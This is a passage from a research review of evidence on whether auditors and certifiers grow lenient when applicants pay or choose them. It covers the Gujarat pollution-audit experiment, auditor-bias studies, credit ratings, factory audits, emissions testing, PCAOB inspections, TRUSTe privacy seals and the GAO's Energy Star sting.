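It is harder to tell which of the changes mattered, because every factory under the new system got all of them. The sample was too small to test them separately, and Duflo and colleagues expected them to depend on one another. If a factory could still choose its auditor, paying auditors from a central fund would not stop it from looking for a lenient one. Without repeat readings, an auditor could take the higher pay and still not measure honestly. The new fee added 21,000 rupees to an auditor's income, less than the roughly 26,000 that honest measurement added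 to its costs.

Readings under the new system were already higher in the first year, before there was any bonus for accuracy, and they rose by a further 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. The bonus may explain this further rise, but this is a comparison over time, and something else may have changed at the same moment.

Auditors also became more accurate at factories under the old system, which still chose and paid them, after a recent reading at one of their factories was repeated. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative. If it is right, surprise re-tests improve accuracy somewhat even where the applicant pays the auditor.

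The 81% fall is therefore the effect of replacing a badly run market with a closely supervised one, and only part of that change was that factories no longer chose or paid their auditors. The figure does not show what share of false passes is caused by applicants paying for certification generally. Lying was also unusually easy in Gujarat because the only official reader of the reports had stopped taking them seriously. Auditors therefore had little of the reputation that keeps certifiers honest in economic models. Even so, the researchers found some sign in separate work that auditors known for accuracy could charge more.

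The law set the limits, and they stayed the same throughout, so the experiment tests strictness and cannot show whether payment also weakens stringency. The audits were also compulsory, so a factory that expected to fail could not lawfully stay out, whereas a firm that expects to fail a voluntary scheme can decline to apply. Compulsion probably brought in more clients with a strong need for a false pass than a voluntary seal would attract.

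### Whether the reform could last

The blogger gulzar05 (2017), in *The plumbing of third party audits*, objects that the result was almost bound to be good, because committed research staff supervised the repeat readings and auditors knew that their pay depended on those readings. The blogger argues that a weak public agency could not keep up two layers of auditing on that scale, and that testing a single, simpler layer would have been more useful. This is a fair warning about copying the design, though it does not undermine the finding that incentives changed the reports. Duflo and colleagues also caution that effects might fade after two years, for instance if the people repeating the readings began to collude with auditors.

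Gujarat adopted much of the design in January 2015. 3ie's *Improved Gujarat's third-party environmental audit norms*, an account by the non-profit that supported the study, lists random allocation of auditors, a predetermined fee and re-checks of the auditors' work. Software now picks the auditor, so neither factories nor officials can choose one. Factories still pay for the audits, but they can no longer negotiate the fee or switch to another auditor.

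Nobody seems to have repeated the original measurements under the statewide system. The closest evidence is a review in *Other important issues*, a 2022 chapter by India's national auditor. The review examined audit reports on 26 large industrial units from 2017 to 2019 and found that only six assessed the total load of air pollution, five of them incorrectly. It also found mismatches between the auditors' air readings and the regulator's, but didn't give their size or direction. These findings suggest careless work and weak follow-up, but they don't show whether false passes had returned.

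National rules issued by the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) also call for random assignment, but another clause lets auditors accept audits assigned by a project's owner. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) notes that the rules do not address conflicts of interest created by how auditors are paid, although they forbid other financial ties between auditor and client.

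### Bias that auditors do not notice

Some psychologists think that unconscious bias is more common among professionals than deliberate fraud, such as recording a reading without taking a sample. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review in 1997, argued that financial auditors cannot be impartial towards companies that hire and can fire them, even if no auditor is corrupt. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for the way conflicts of interest compromise people, often without their knowledge. If these psychologists are right, penalties for lying will miss much of the problem, because the biased auditors do not think they are lying.

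Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested this on 139 auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five accounting problems that the rules did not clearly settle. In one, a sports retailer had sold one-year, three-year and lifetime memberships and counted all the fees as income for the current year. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, and those working for the investor 21%. The figures the auditors themselves gave for each case favoured the company when it was the client, but not by enough to rule out chance.

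The eight-percentage-point difference between the groups is modest, but only the wording of their questionnaires differed. There was no real client, and no one's fee depended on the answer. The auditors were also on their guard. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias". However, the problems were deliberately ambiguous, so the experiment provides little evidence about cases with a clear right answer, such as whether a reading is above a legal limit.

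Two further experiments, each with 112 paid volunteers, were designed to find the cause. Volunteers played the buyer and seller of a company, and each had an agent. The agents first advised their own side. They then privately gave the experimenter an estimate of the company's value, and earned $3 if it was within $3 million of an expert panel's figure of $14 million. In the first of these experiments, the private estimates averaged $17.6 million among sellers' agents and $9.8 million among buyers' agents, although both had read the same file.

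The researchers gave some agents a fixed fee, some a share of their side's gains, and some the chance of more business from the client. The agents' private estimates did not differ significantly between these groups. Agents on a fixed fee leaned towards their side although they gained nothing by it. However, the experiment had only 56 agents across six combinations of role and pay, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay.

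The last experiment gave every agent a fixed fee and varied how well agents knew their clients. Familiarity made no significant difference either, though agents who never met the client were somewhat less biased. Agents knew they were biased but underestimated by how much. Sellers' agents thought their role had raised their estimates by $1.1 million, but their estimates were $2.4 million above the experts' figure. In a bet on their own accuracy, 57% wagered that their estimates were within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, but only 25% were.

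These results come closest to the case of an assessor who is lenient because of his goal rather than his fee. If working for one side can bias a person's private judgment without any financial reward, working for a body whose mission is to spread a technology might do so too. This is an extrapolation, because the agents were helping a particular person win a negotiation, and none of these experiments gave assessors a general goal such as wider adoption. Moore and colleagues also concede that agents may have kept their private estimates close to their public advice to look consistent, and that, unlike real auditors, participants faced no punishment for fraud.

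A second opinion may not remove such a bias. Bloomberg BNA's *Study Suggests Audit Reviews Can Absorb Biases of Auditors* (2015) describes an online experiment in which learning whether an auditor liked the client's financial controller swayed people reviewing the auditor's work. Disclosing a conflict of interest may not help either. Sah repeated an earlier experiment and confirmed its main result, that advisers gave more biased advice when their conflict was disclosed. Her other experiments found that disclosure made advice less biased in some settings.

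The main experimental challenge to the claim that impartial auditing is impossible is King's earlier study, *An Experimental Investigation of Self-Serving Biases in an Auditing Trust Game* (2002), which predates Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's. Participants played either managers or auditors. Managers could send messages that the auditors had no good reason to believe, and these messages led auditors to trust managers more than they should have. The bias disappeared when the auditors belonged to groups that put social pressure on members to follow group norms. King concluded that auditors can be impartial in the right professional surroundings. However, a laboratory group is a weak substitute for a profession, and the norms of a real audit firm may favour keeping clients. There seems to be no direct replication of the 2010 experiment on working auditors, so the size of its effect, and whether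 strong professional norms would remove it, remain uncertain.

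## Statistical studies of payment, competition and inspection

Real markets sometimes change in ways that come close to an experiment. For example, a rating agency starts charging a different customer, a rival grows faster in some industries than in others, or a government refuses to let foreign inspectors in. Researchers can compare the certifiers that such a change affected with those it did not, and attribute any gap that opens between them to the change. However, the two groups might have diverged anyway, a possibility that the lottery in Gujarat ruled out. Such studies cover credit ratings, factory audits, vehicle emissions tests and company accounts. They provide evidence about payment by applicants, competition between certifiers and outside oversight, but none compares a certifier that wants to promote a product with one that does not.

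### Standard & Poor's starts charging bond issuers

Rating agencies once sold their ratings to investors. In 1970 Moody's began charging bond issuers instead, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) cites earlier research that the change coincided with the spread of cheap photocopying, which let investors pass ratings on without paying. If photocopying was the cause, the agencies switched for a reason unrelated to the bonds they were rating.

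For four years, Moody's and S&P rated the same bonds, but only Moody's charged the issuers. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P began charging issuers in July 1974, its ratings were lower than Moody's ratings of the same bonds. Afterwards, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared. Using Moody's as the benchmark removes the effect of anything that would have changed both agencies' opinion of a bond, such as a recession.

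The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this cut the interest rate on a bond by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, which saved the issuer $51,000 a year at 1974 prices. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees, or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating because the bonds had lower credit quality. A general change in S&P's methods should have raised the ratings of other bonds as well.

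The main rival explanation is that S&P's ratings rose because they became better. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) finds that once agencies charged issuers, their ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to those of agencies that investors paid. This is plausible because, as Becker and Milbourn note, agencies use a company's private information only if the company pays them. Before it charged issuers, S&P may therefore have been too pessimistic about companies it knew little about. The rise was concentrated in high-fee and riskier bonds, which fits a conflict of interest more naturally, although an agency might also work harder for clients who pay more. Both explanations can be true, since an agency can get better at ranking bonds and still rate them all too generously.

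Charging investors for ratings would not remove the conflict entirely, because an investor who already owns a bond would want it to be rated highly. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarises an experiment in which the paying investor's position biased participants' ratings, though less so when the rated company had more sophisticated investors.

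### Factory audits paid for by the supplier or the buyer

Clothing and toy brands hire auditors to check working conditions at the factories that supply them. The audit may be paid for by the brand, the factory or the factory's agent. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The auditors used a common list of yes-or-no items, such as whether emergency exits were locked. The study's statistical model gives each factory its own baseline, so a factory that is always well run does not distort the result.

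Auditors recorded 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid, which lowers the average from 6.5 to 5.9. They recorded 4% fewer when someone on the team had audited that factory before, and 0.14 more for each extra training course the team had taken. On these figures, having the factory pay lowers the count about as much as using a team with four fewer courses.

Factories that pay for their own audits might simply have fewer violations, but Short and colleagues learned in interviews that the brand nearly always decided who paid, and that the decision did not depend on the factory's attitude, its violation rate or how fast it was improving. They also allowed for successive audits tending to find fewer violations. But nobody re-inspected the factories, so the study could not distinguish leniency from a real improvement that coincided with a change of payer. Payment was also a background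 variable in the study, not one of its main hypotheses.

A more recent laboratory experiment, *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, separates the effects of being chosen and being paid by a supplier, which usually go together. Participants who played auditors were more lenient when the supplier had both chosen and paid them, especially when the evidence pointed to bad practices. Participants the supplier had paid but not chosen were no more lenient than others. The lenient auditors did not think better of the supplier, so they seem to have been knowingly returning a favour. This differs from the unconscious bias that Moore and colleagues reported among accountants.

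The experiment is also hard to reconcile with the 8% difference in real audits, where the brands seem to have made most of the decisions. One possible explanation is that a factory that pays is a source of future business, whereas a supplier in the laboratory experiment is not. The distinction between choosing and paying may matter little for certification at present, because applicants usually do both. It matters more for reform, because a scheme that assigned certifiers at random could perhaps still charge applicants.

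Who employs the auditor also makes a difference. *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution* (Palmarozzo, 2023) includes a study, written with Short and Toffel, of a global clothing brand that used both its own staff and outside firms to audit suppliers. The brand's own staff recorded more violations. The outside firms did better where the brand's staff audited in the same market, and both did better when a different organisation had carried out the previous audit. The researchers' explanation is that an outside auditor has less reason to cover up for a factory but more opportunity to cut corners unnoticed.

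This is a rare comparison of inspectors with different motives, and it bears indirectly on certification meant to promote adoption. The brand's staff were the stricter group, although the brand wanted to buy from these factories, which might have made them lenient. The brand would have suffered the scandal if they had missed something. A body that promotes a product may be just as careful if it expects to share the blame for a bad one.

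Palmarozzo also compared remote and in-person audits of compliance with management-system standards, which include ISO/IEC 42001. Remote auditors recorded fewer violations, possibly because they found it harder to gather evidence. The difference was smaller for teams that had previously made more in-person visits. A certifier that moves its audits online to save time could therefore become less strict without any change in who pays it.

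### Fitch's growth and the quality of ratings

Two agencies, Moody's and S&P, dominated corporate bond ratings until Fitch expanded in the late 1990s. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Between the first and second halves of 1995–2006, its average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate but only from 12% to 15% in air, water and road transport. Becker and Milbourn asked whether Moody's and S&P's ratings changed more in industries where Fitch's share grew more.

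An increase of 14 percentage points in Fitch's market share, one standard deviation, went with a rise in ratings equivalent to one company in five moving up one step, for example from A− to A. When Becker and Milbourn compared each company with itself over time and adjusted for its finances, the effect shrank to about one company in nine and the statistical evidence was weaker. For individual bonds, the effect was one in 17.

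Ratings also became less informative. This is more worrying than a small upward drift, which might be harmless if investors knew about it and discounted it. S&P sorts companies into investment grade and a riskier speculative grade. In one of the study's calculations, speculative-grade companies were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as investment-grade ones where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high. Where Fitch's share was high, ratings also explained less of the variation in the interest rates investors demanded.

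Accounting ratios predicted default as well in the industries where Fitch grew fastest as they did elsewhere, which suggests that these industries were not already harder to rate. Fitch's share was also unrelated to an industry's profitability or to growth in its borrowing. Ratings shopping does not easily explain the pattern, because Moody's and S&P rated essentially all taxable corporate bonds sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer paid. An issuer therefore could not suppress a bad rating by refusing to pay for it.

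Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), however, re-examined the same measure in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* and found no link between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings after controlling for unobserved industry features that could influence both. Evidence on government bonds is also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, finds that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after a fourth agency, DBRS, did. DBRS itself appears to have been fairly lenient to win business, so a lenient entrant does not always make its rivals more lenient. Pressure from regulators weakened the tendency to inflate ratings.

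The corporate results are therefore good evidence that competition can lower the quality of ratings, but poor evidence of how much.

### Emissions tests and customers who leave

New York State requires cars to pass an emissions test and licenses private garages to carry it out. The state fixes the fee, which was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere in the period studied. Garages therefore cannot compete on price, but they can attract customers by passing cars that should fail. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues examined 28 million tests at 11,423 testing stations from 2007 to 2010.

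Most of the stations also repair cars, so a customer is worth far more to them than the test fee. Servicing and repairs for a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example, cost an estimated $2,200 a year. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the following year. A station that fails a car may earn money from repairing it, but the owner can have it re-tested elsewhere. Stations therefore still have a strong incentive to pass cars even when the test fee is fixed.

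Bennett and colleagues counted each station's rivals within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks. The average pass rate was 93%. Each additional rival raised it by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points, so about one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed passed. The first rival had about three times this effect, and the pass rate kept rising until a station had about six rivals.

Dense neighbourhoods might have better-maintained cars, so the study adjusts for each car's make, model, age, mileage and neighbourhood. It then looks at groups of tests in which competition should matter more or less. Some figures in the table combine two of the study's estimates.

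| Tests | Change in pass rate for each extra nearby rival (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All stations and cars | +0.09 |
| Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 | +0.25 |
| Cars from model year 2001 onwards | about 0 |
| Established stations | +0.07 |
| Stations in their first year of testing | +0.29 |
| Ordinary cars | +0.11 |
| Luxury cars | no clear change |
| Stations that test only their own fleets | no rise |

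Fleet stations, run by organisations such as police departments and electricity companies, have no customers to lose. If garages in dense areas passed more cars because mechanics there learned tricks from one another, fleet stations in those areas should also have passed more. Owners of luxury cars are less inclined to shop around, and competition made no clear difference to their cars' test results.

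Competition raised pass rates only for older cars, whose results were easier to fake. The test reads the car's diagnostic computer. A mechanic can erase a stored fault, but this also resets several indicators, which return to "ready" only after the car has been driven for a while. Cars from 2000 or earlier could take the test with two indicators still unset, and newer cars with only one. Researchers at the University of California, Riverside had found that with two allowed, half the failing cars they reset could pass before the warning light came back on, and that allowing only one halved the opportunity for fraud. Leaving testers less room to cheat can apparently keep competition from corrupting a test.

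Competition increased leniency more at new stations than at established ones, but new stations were stricter when they had no rivals. Bennett and colleagues estimate that a new station becomes more lenient than an established one only when it has about five rivals nearby. Individual inspectors' greed explains little of this leniency, because inspectors earn an hourly wage and, according to earlier work they cite, adopt their new employer's pass rate when they change jobs.

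The study infers leniency from pass rates and does not re-test any cars. It also measures only the effect of an extra nearby rival. A station with no rival within two blocks still competes with stations further away, so the total effect of letting customers choose could be much larger. Estimates from California, Mexico and New York for an older exhaust-pipe test suggest that stations fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of failing cars.

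The law set the emissions limits, so these results concern only strictness. Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and manipulation by experts* examines what happens when a state tightens the limits. More than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed as soon as the change took effect. A scheme owner that tightens its written standard in response to criticism may therefore achieve much less than it appears to.

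### When reputation keeps raters honest

Certifiers reply that their business depends on being believed. Moody's chief executive Raymond McDaniel said that in his industry "reputational capital is more important", and some evidence supports him. Covitz and Harrison, whose study Becker and Milbourn discuss, found that concern for reputation outweighed conflicts of interest at Moody's and S&P between 1997 and 2002. Fitch was still small for much of that time, and Becker and Milbourn do not think the finding contradicts their own results. They argue that Fitch's growth reduced the future profits that had made the two larger agencies' reputations worth protecting.

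Competition does not always weaken reputation. Ratings of insurance companies became more informative when S&P began to compete with A.M. Best, until then the only rater. Competition also seems to make stock analysts more accurate. Becker and Milbourn point out that investors who use the analysts' forecasts pay for them, at least indirectly, and can see within months whether they were right. A rating agency, by contrast, may rate a bond ten or twenty years before it matures.

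For reputation to keep a certifier strict, it also has to depend on people who want strictness. A New York garage that passes polluting cars gains a good reputation among the drivers who choose it, and the people who breathe the exhaust are not its customers. Buyers of a certified product are more like the investors, because they can in principle stop trusting a seal, unless they need it only to satisfy a rule. Short and Toffel's review *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring* lists other conditions under which monitors tend to be more lenient, including a long relationship with the client and the chance to sell it other services.

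### Inspecting the auditors

Companies in the United States still choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts, but after the Enron scandal Congress created a regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), to inspect the auditors' work. Some proposals for overseeing AI auditors use the PCAOB as a model. Its history is a test of whether outside inspection makes auditors stricter when their clients still pay them.

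Almost every American auditor of listed companies came under PCAOB inspection, leaving few uninspected auditors to compare them with. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, instead compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. The PCAOB is supposed to inspect these auditors too, but some governments do not allow it in. Auditors it could inspect more often warned that a client might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls than those it could not. Their clients also did less to make their profits look better. The two groups of auditors showed no observable difference before inspections began, and the gap appeared both in countries with their own audit regulator and in countries without one.

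Countries whose governments keep inspectors out may differ from others in ways that also affect auditing. There was no earlier gap between the two groups, so such differences are less likely to explain the result, but some other change in those countries at the same time could still explain it. An auditor who fears an inspector may also warn too often, so more warnings are not necessarily more accurate ones. The decline in flattering accounts makes this somewhat less of a concern.

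Inspection also seems to improve work that the inspectors don't check. *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality* (Fung, Raman and Zhu, 2017) examined foreign auditors' work in 55 countries for clients without an American listing. These audits improved after the auditor's first inspection, and by more than they had under the threat of inspection alone. In Gujarat, by contrast, auditors who worked under both the old and new systems reported more honestly at factories under the new one than at those under the old. An inspection that criticises a firm's general methods may change its habits, while re-testing particular readings mainly improves the accuracy of those readings.

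*Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015) found that share prices responded more strongly to unexpected profits after audit inspections began, which suggests that investors put more trust in the reported figures. The study relied on inspections reaching companies at different times, depending on their auditor and the end of their financial year. *Insights into auditor public oversight boards* concludes that the weight of the evidence favours inspection, but notes that most of that evidence concerns the PCAOB and that the model has strong critics.

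The most recent figures are harder to interpret. The PCAOB publishes the share of inspected audits in which the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. For the four largest firms, it fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025, according to Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*. Ernst & Young and Deloitte were each at 5%. In September 2025 the board's acting chair, George Botic, credited the firms' own efforts, as Thomson Reuters reported in *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025).

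CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) casts doubt on whether better auditing fully explains the four firms' improvement from 2024 to 2025. By its calculation, chance alone would produce that improvement only once in 14,000 times. Something must therefore have changed, whether the audits, the way inspectors worked or the regulator's attitude.

The US audit regulator's attitude to enforcement seems to be changing. Erica Williams, chair of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, left under pressure in July 2025. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that disciplinary actions fell from 51 to 37 that year and penalties halved to about $17.6 million. Most of that year's cases were completed before she left. Regulators elsewhere saw no improvement in inspection findings. Thomson Reuters's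 *Global Audit Regulators Report Slight Rise in Inspection Findings in 2025 Survey* describes a worldwide survey in which inspectors had findings in 292 of 836 audits, or 35%.

However, inspectors still found deficiencies in about a third of the audits they examined at two smaller American firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, so they had not stopped looking. *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, from the audit industry's own Center for Audit Quality, also warns against reading too much into rises or falls in deficiency rates, because inspectors do not examine a representative sample, which makes years and firms hard to compare. A deficiency means that the auditor checked too little, but the accounts may still be correct. The Center notes that only one of the 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led a company to correct its accounts.

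When an inspectorate finds fewer faults, auditors may have become stricter or inspectors more lenient. The inspectorate's own statistics cannot show which, so a second team would have to re-examine a sample of the same audits without knowing the first team's verdict.

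## Independent re-tests of certified websites, products and carbon credits

Outsiders seldom re-examine a certifier's decisions, but they have done so for privacy seals on websites, the Energy Star label on household and office products, European approvals of hip implants, and credits for cutting carbon emissions. Most of these certifiers took fees from the applicants they judged, so their cases are mainly evidence on whether payment by applicants weakens rigour. Energy Star is evidence on whether a promotional purpose weakens it, because the US government created the label to get people to buy efficient products and at first approved most of those products itself.

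The independent testers did not always test against the certifier's standard. A website or forest project can meet a weak written standard and still let down the people who relied on its certificate. In that case, the problem is the weak standard rather than a false pass.

### Privacy seals on websites

According to Edelman, TRUSTe's founders were reputable companies that preferred private certification to the regulation that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer regulator, was threatening. In 1999 the FTC endorsed privacy seals as an alternative to comprehensive rules. TRUSTe charged its members up to $7,999 a year. Its main rival, the Better Business Bureau's BBBOnline privacy seal, cost up to $7,000.

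Edelman studied how certified sites behaved using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software typed a different email address into each sign-up form and counted the messages that followed. It also installed each program the sites offered on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. His sample was about half a million of the most visited sites, and the table gives his counts.

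| | Sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe members | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| All other sites | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnline privacy members | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| All other sites | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

TRUSTe's members were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as other sites. They still did worse when Edelman adjusted for popularity, and when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

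The evidence for BBBOnline is weaker. Three of its members failed, compared with about seven if they had failed at the same rate as other sites, and that difference could easily be chance. Among sites with forms or downloads, the estimate suggests that BBBOnline's members were worse, though this could also be chance. The difference between the two seals is too large to be chance, but these figures don't show whether BBBOnline's members were better than sites with no seal.

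The 5.4% does not measure how often TRUSTe certified sites that failed its standard, because its rules put no limit on how many emails a site could send or what software it could offer. One member, Maxmoolah, generated 485 emails a week to a single address, but its privacy policy openly allowed it to share addresses with other firms, so it may well have met the standard. Edelman defends his measure by arguing that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good practice and did not study the rules behind it. That is probably true, but it means his main result is stronger evidence of a weak standard, and of the kind of firm a weak standard attracts, than of careless checking.

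He does have some evidence on TRUSTe's checking. TRUSTe relied mostly on applicants' self-assessments. It received 3,416 complaints about members from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change anything. It had revoked two certificates in ten years.

BBBOnline required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, have a satisfactory complaints record and follow about three dozen rules. It also charged applicants, so charging them does not by itself make a seal as poor as TRUSTe's. But BBBOnline grew slowly. It had a backlog of applications, had issued only 631 certificates, and eventually closed the privacy seal to new applicants. The Bureau's other seal, which involved less scrutiny of each firm, had some 50,000 members, and Edelman found them somewhat less trustworthy. Coglianese and Nash found the same trade-off between growth and high standards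 in the EPA's voluntary programmes.

Edelman also tested whether TRUSTe's membership got worse over time, which few studies of any certifier have tried. He took old membership lists from the Internet Archive and looked up each site's SiteAdvisor rating. None of the 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, but 1.8% of the 1,467 members in January 2000 were, and 3.4% of the 1,554 in January 2006. The last figure is below 5.4% apparently because it covers all members, including those outside his sample of popular sites. Membership growth explains only the rise before 2000, since TRUSTe had nearly as many members then as in 2006.

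SiteAdvisor's ratings were all recent, which weakens the test. Edelman had to assume that a site that behaved badly in 2006 had always done so. Dishonest sites that had shut down by then could not be rated, which would make the early lists look cleaner than they were.

Even if the trend is real, TRUSTe did not loosen its written standard. It first required only that a site have a privacy policy, and later added substantive rules. The decline in membership therefore looks more like Edelman's slow-learner model than like erosion of the standard.

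TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study. The company wrote that 12% of applicants did not earn a certificate and that every successful applicant had to change something first. It conceded that a programme like its own "will err on the side of rating companies as trustworthy", but said SiteAdvisor sometimes erred in the other direction. It said that, of the four members Edelman had singled out, two had left, a third had appeared on its list through a database error, and the fourth would have to submit its software to a new programme. Edelman answered in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that one of the departed firms had held its certificate for at least 13 months and the other for at least eight. TRUSTe had also wrongly listed some of the third firm's sister sites for at least 17 months.

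In the comments under TRUSTe's post, Carolyn Hodge defended the company by saying that Edelman's job was to weed out the bad guys, whereas "our job is to make companies change". This is a respectable aim for a trade body, but it gives a certifier a reason to keep a bad member on its list while they improve, and visitors to the member's site see the same seal throughout.

The clearest evidence of lax checking came in November 2014, when the FTC announced a settlement with TRUSTe. The company had told the public that it reviewed every member each year, but the FTC charged that it had skipped more than 1,000 of these reviews between 2006 and January 2013. If TRUSTe still had about 1,550 members throughout, that would be roughly one review in ten. TRUSTe paid $200,000, and the FTC's final order barred it from misrepresenting how it certifies. The FTC held TRUSTe to its own promise, so the choice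 of test cannot explain the failure. The missed reviews began two years before TRUSTe changed from a non-profit to a for-profit company in 2008, so a wish for profit cannot account for all of them. The FTC did not report how many of the unreviewed sites would have failed.

### Energy Star and the petrol-powered alarm clock

The EPA launched Energy Star in 1992 as a label for efficient computers and monitors, and later ran it jointly with the Department of Energy. By 2009 it covered more than 60 kinds of product and over 40,000 models, which were generally 10% to 25% more efficient than federal law required. Federal agencies had to buy products with the label or a similar federal designation, and the 2009 economic stimulus provided about $300 million for rebates on labelled appliances.

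For most kinds of product, manufacturers reported their own energy figures to the government's contractors. They had no rival certifiers to choose from, and the agencies would not lose a client by refusing a product. But the agencies did want people to buy efficient products.

In *Energy Star Program* (2010), the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested how carefully agencies checked applications for the Energy Star label. Investigators invented four manufacturers, with websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones, and applied for the label for 20 products that did not exist. All four firms became Energy Star partners within two weeks and could download the label before any of their products had been approved. The agencies approved 15 of the products, refused two and had not answered on the other three when the investigation ended.

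One of the 15 was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. The investigators submitted it through an automated online form, and EPA officials later said that probably nobody had read the description, because the energy figures were plausible. The picture of an approved air cleaner showed a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips stuck to it. The programme asked for a computer monitor's details quickly so that it could list the model before the holiday shopping season, then approved it within 30 minutes. Officials queried a dehumidifier that was claimed to be 20% more efficient than any on the list, but were satisfied when the investigators repeated the claim by email. Real companies then tried to buy from the invented firms, one of which received requests for large recurring orders of a power adapter.

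Only four of the 20 products needed confirmation from an independent body. Officials contacted that body about a ventilating fan, learned that it had never tested the fan, and refused the application. A similar requirement kept a light bulb from being certified. Officials accepted the applicant's word that an air cleaner met a safety standard, and they never responded to the application for a string of decorative lights. Asking the independent body directly was evidently enough to catch an invented product.

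GAO had written its applications so that every product met the criteria on paper. The test therefore shows that the agencies took manufacturers' claims on trust, and 15 out of 20 is not an estimate of the share of real labelled products that fell short.

The agencies replied that they had other safeguards once a product was on sale. Competitors tested one another's appliances and reported cheating, which had led the Energy Department to act over some LG refrigerators. The EPA tested popular products itself, and application forms warned that false statements were a crime. But the government did little testing. EPA's *Integrity Report 2007* gave a total of 172 models tested up to then, in ten categories.

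The hurry to list a monitor before the holidays suggests that the wish to promote efficient products played some part in this. But the EPA had automated the online form to save administrative costs, and it blamed limited resources for the small number of tests, so an underfunded scheme with no promotional purpose might have behaved similarly. The programme had not become less rigorous over time either, since GAO pointed out that Energy Star had been labelling monitors for 18 years without independent verification.

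The EPA published a plan for independent testing in December 2009, while GAO was still investigating. Two years earlier, the EPA's own inspector general had found no evidence that self-certification worked. The Congressional Research Service's *ENERGY STAR Program* explains that since 2011 a product has needed a test in a recognised laboratory and a third party's certificate before it can carry the Energy Star label. Manufacturers can still use their own laboratories if they take part in a supervised testing programme, according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Third-party verification required for Energy Star products*.

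The reform let manufacturers choose among more than 20 certifiers, an arrangement that other evidence gives reason to distrust. The EPA included some safeguards. According to an EPA filing, certifiers must tell the agency about products they find ineligible. This makes it harder for a manufacturer to hide a refusal and try another certifier. Certifiers must also re-test products already on sale. When the scheme began, Energy Star's rules called for re-testing at least a tenth of certified models.

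The EPA's *ENERGY STAR Labeled Products* (2024) reports that certifiers re-tested 1,218 models in 2023 and that 94% complied. The EPA disqualified 74 models that year, most of them lights.

| Product | Models re-tested in 2023 | Models disqualified in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Light bulbs | 21 | 18 |
| Light fittings | 79 | 25 |
| Decorative light strings | 32 | 2 |
| Everything else | 1,086 | 29 |

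Some of the disqualified models had failed in an earlier year's tests, so the two columns do not quite match and do not show that 18 out of 21 bulbs failed. Lighting still did much worse than the other products, where disqualifications came to under 3% of the models tested.

The overall figure could overestimate or underestimate the rate of false passes. Under Energy Star's current rules, the EPA may nominate up to half of the models for re-testing, and the certifiers pick the rest at random. If the agency nominates products it suspects, the failure rate will be higher than for labelled goods in general. But certifiers run the re-tests, and finding many failures may embarrass them, which could lower the reported rate.

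From 2013, when a compact fluorescent bulb failed testing, the EPA made the company selling it re-test other models from the same factory and show that the factory had improved its quality control. According to Energy Star's archive page, the disqualification rate for these bulbs then "decreased meaningfully", though the page gives no figure. The agency later put LED bulb makers with high failure rates under similar oversight.

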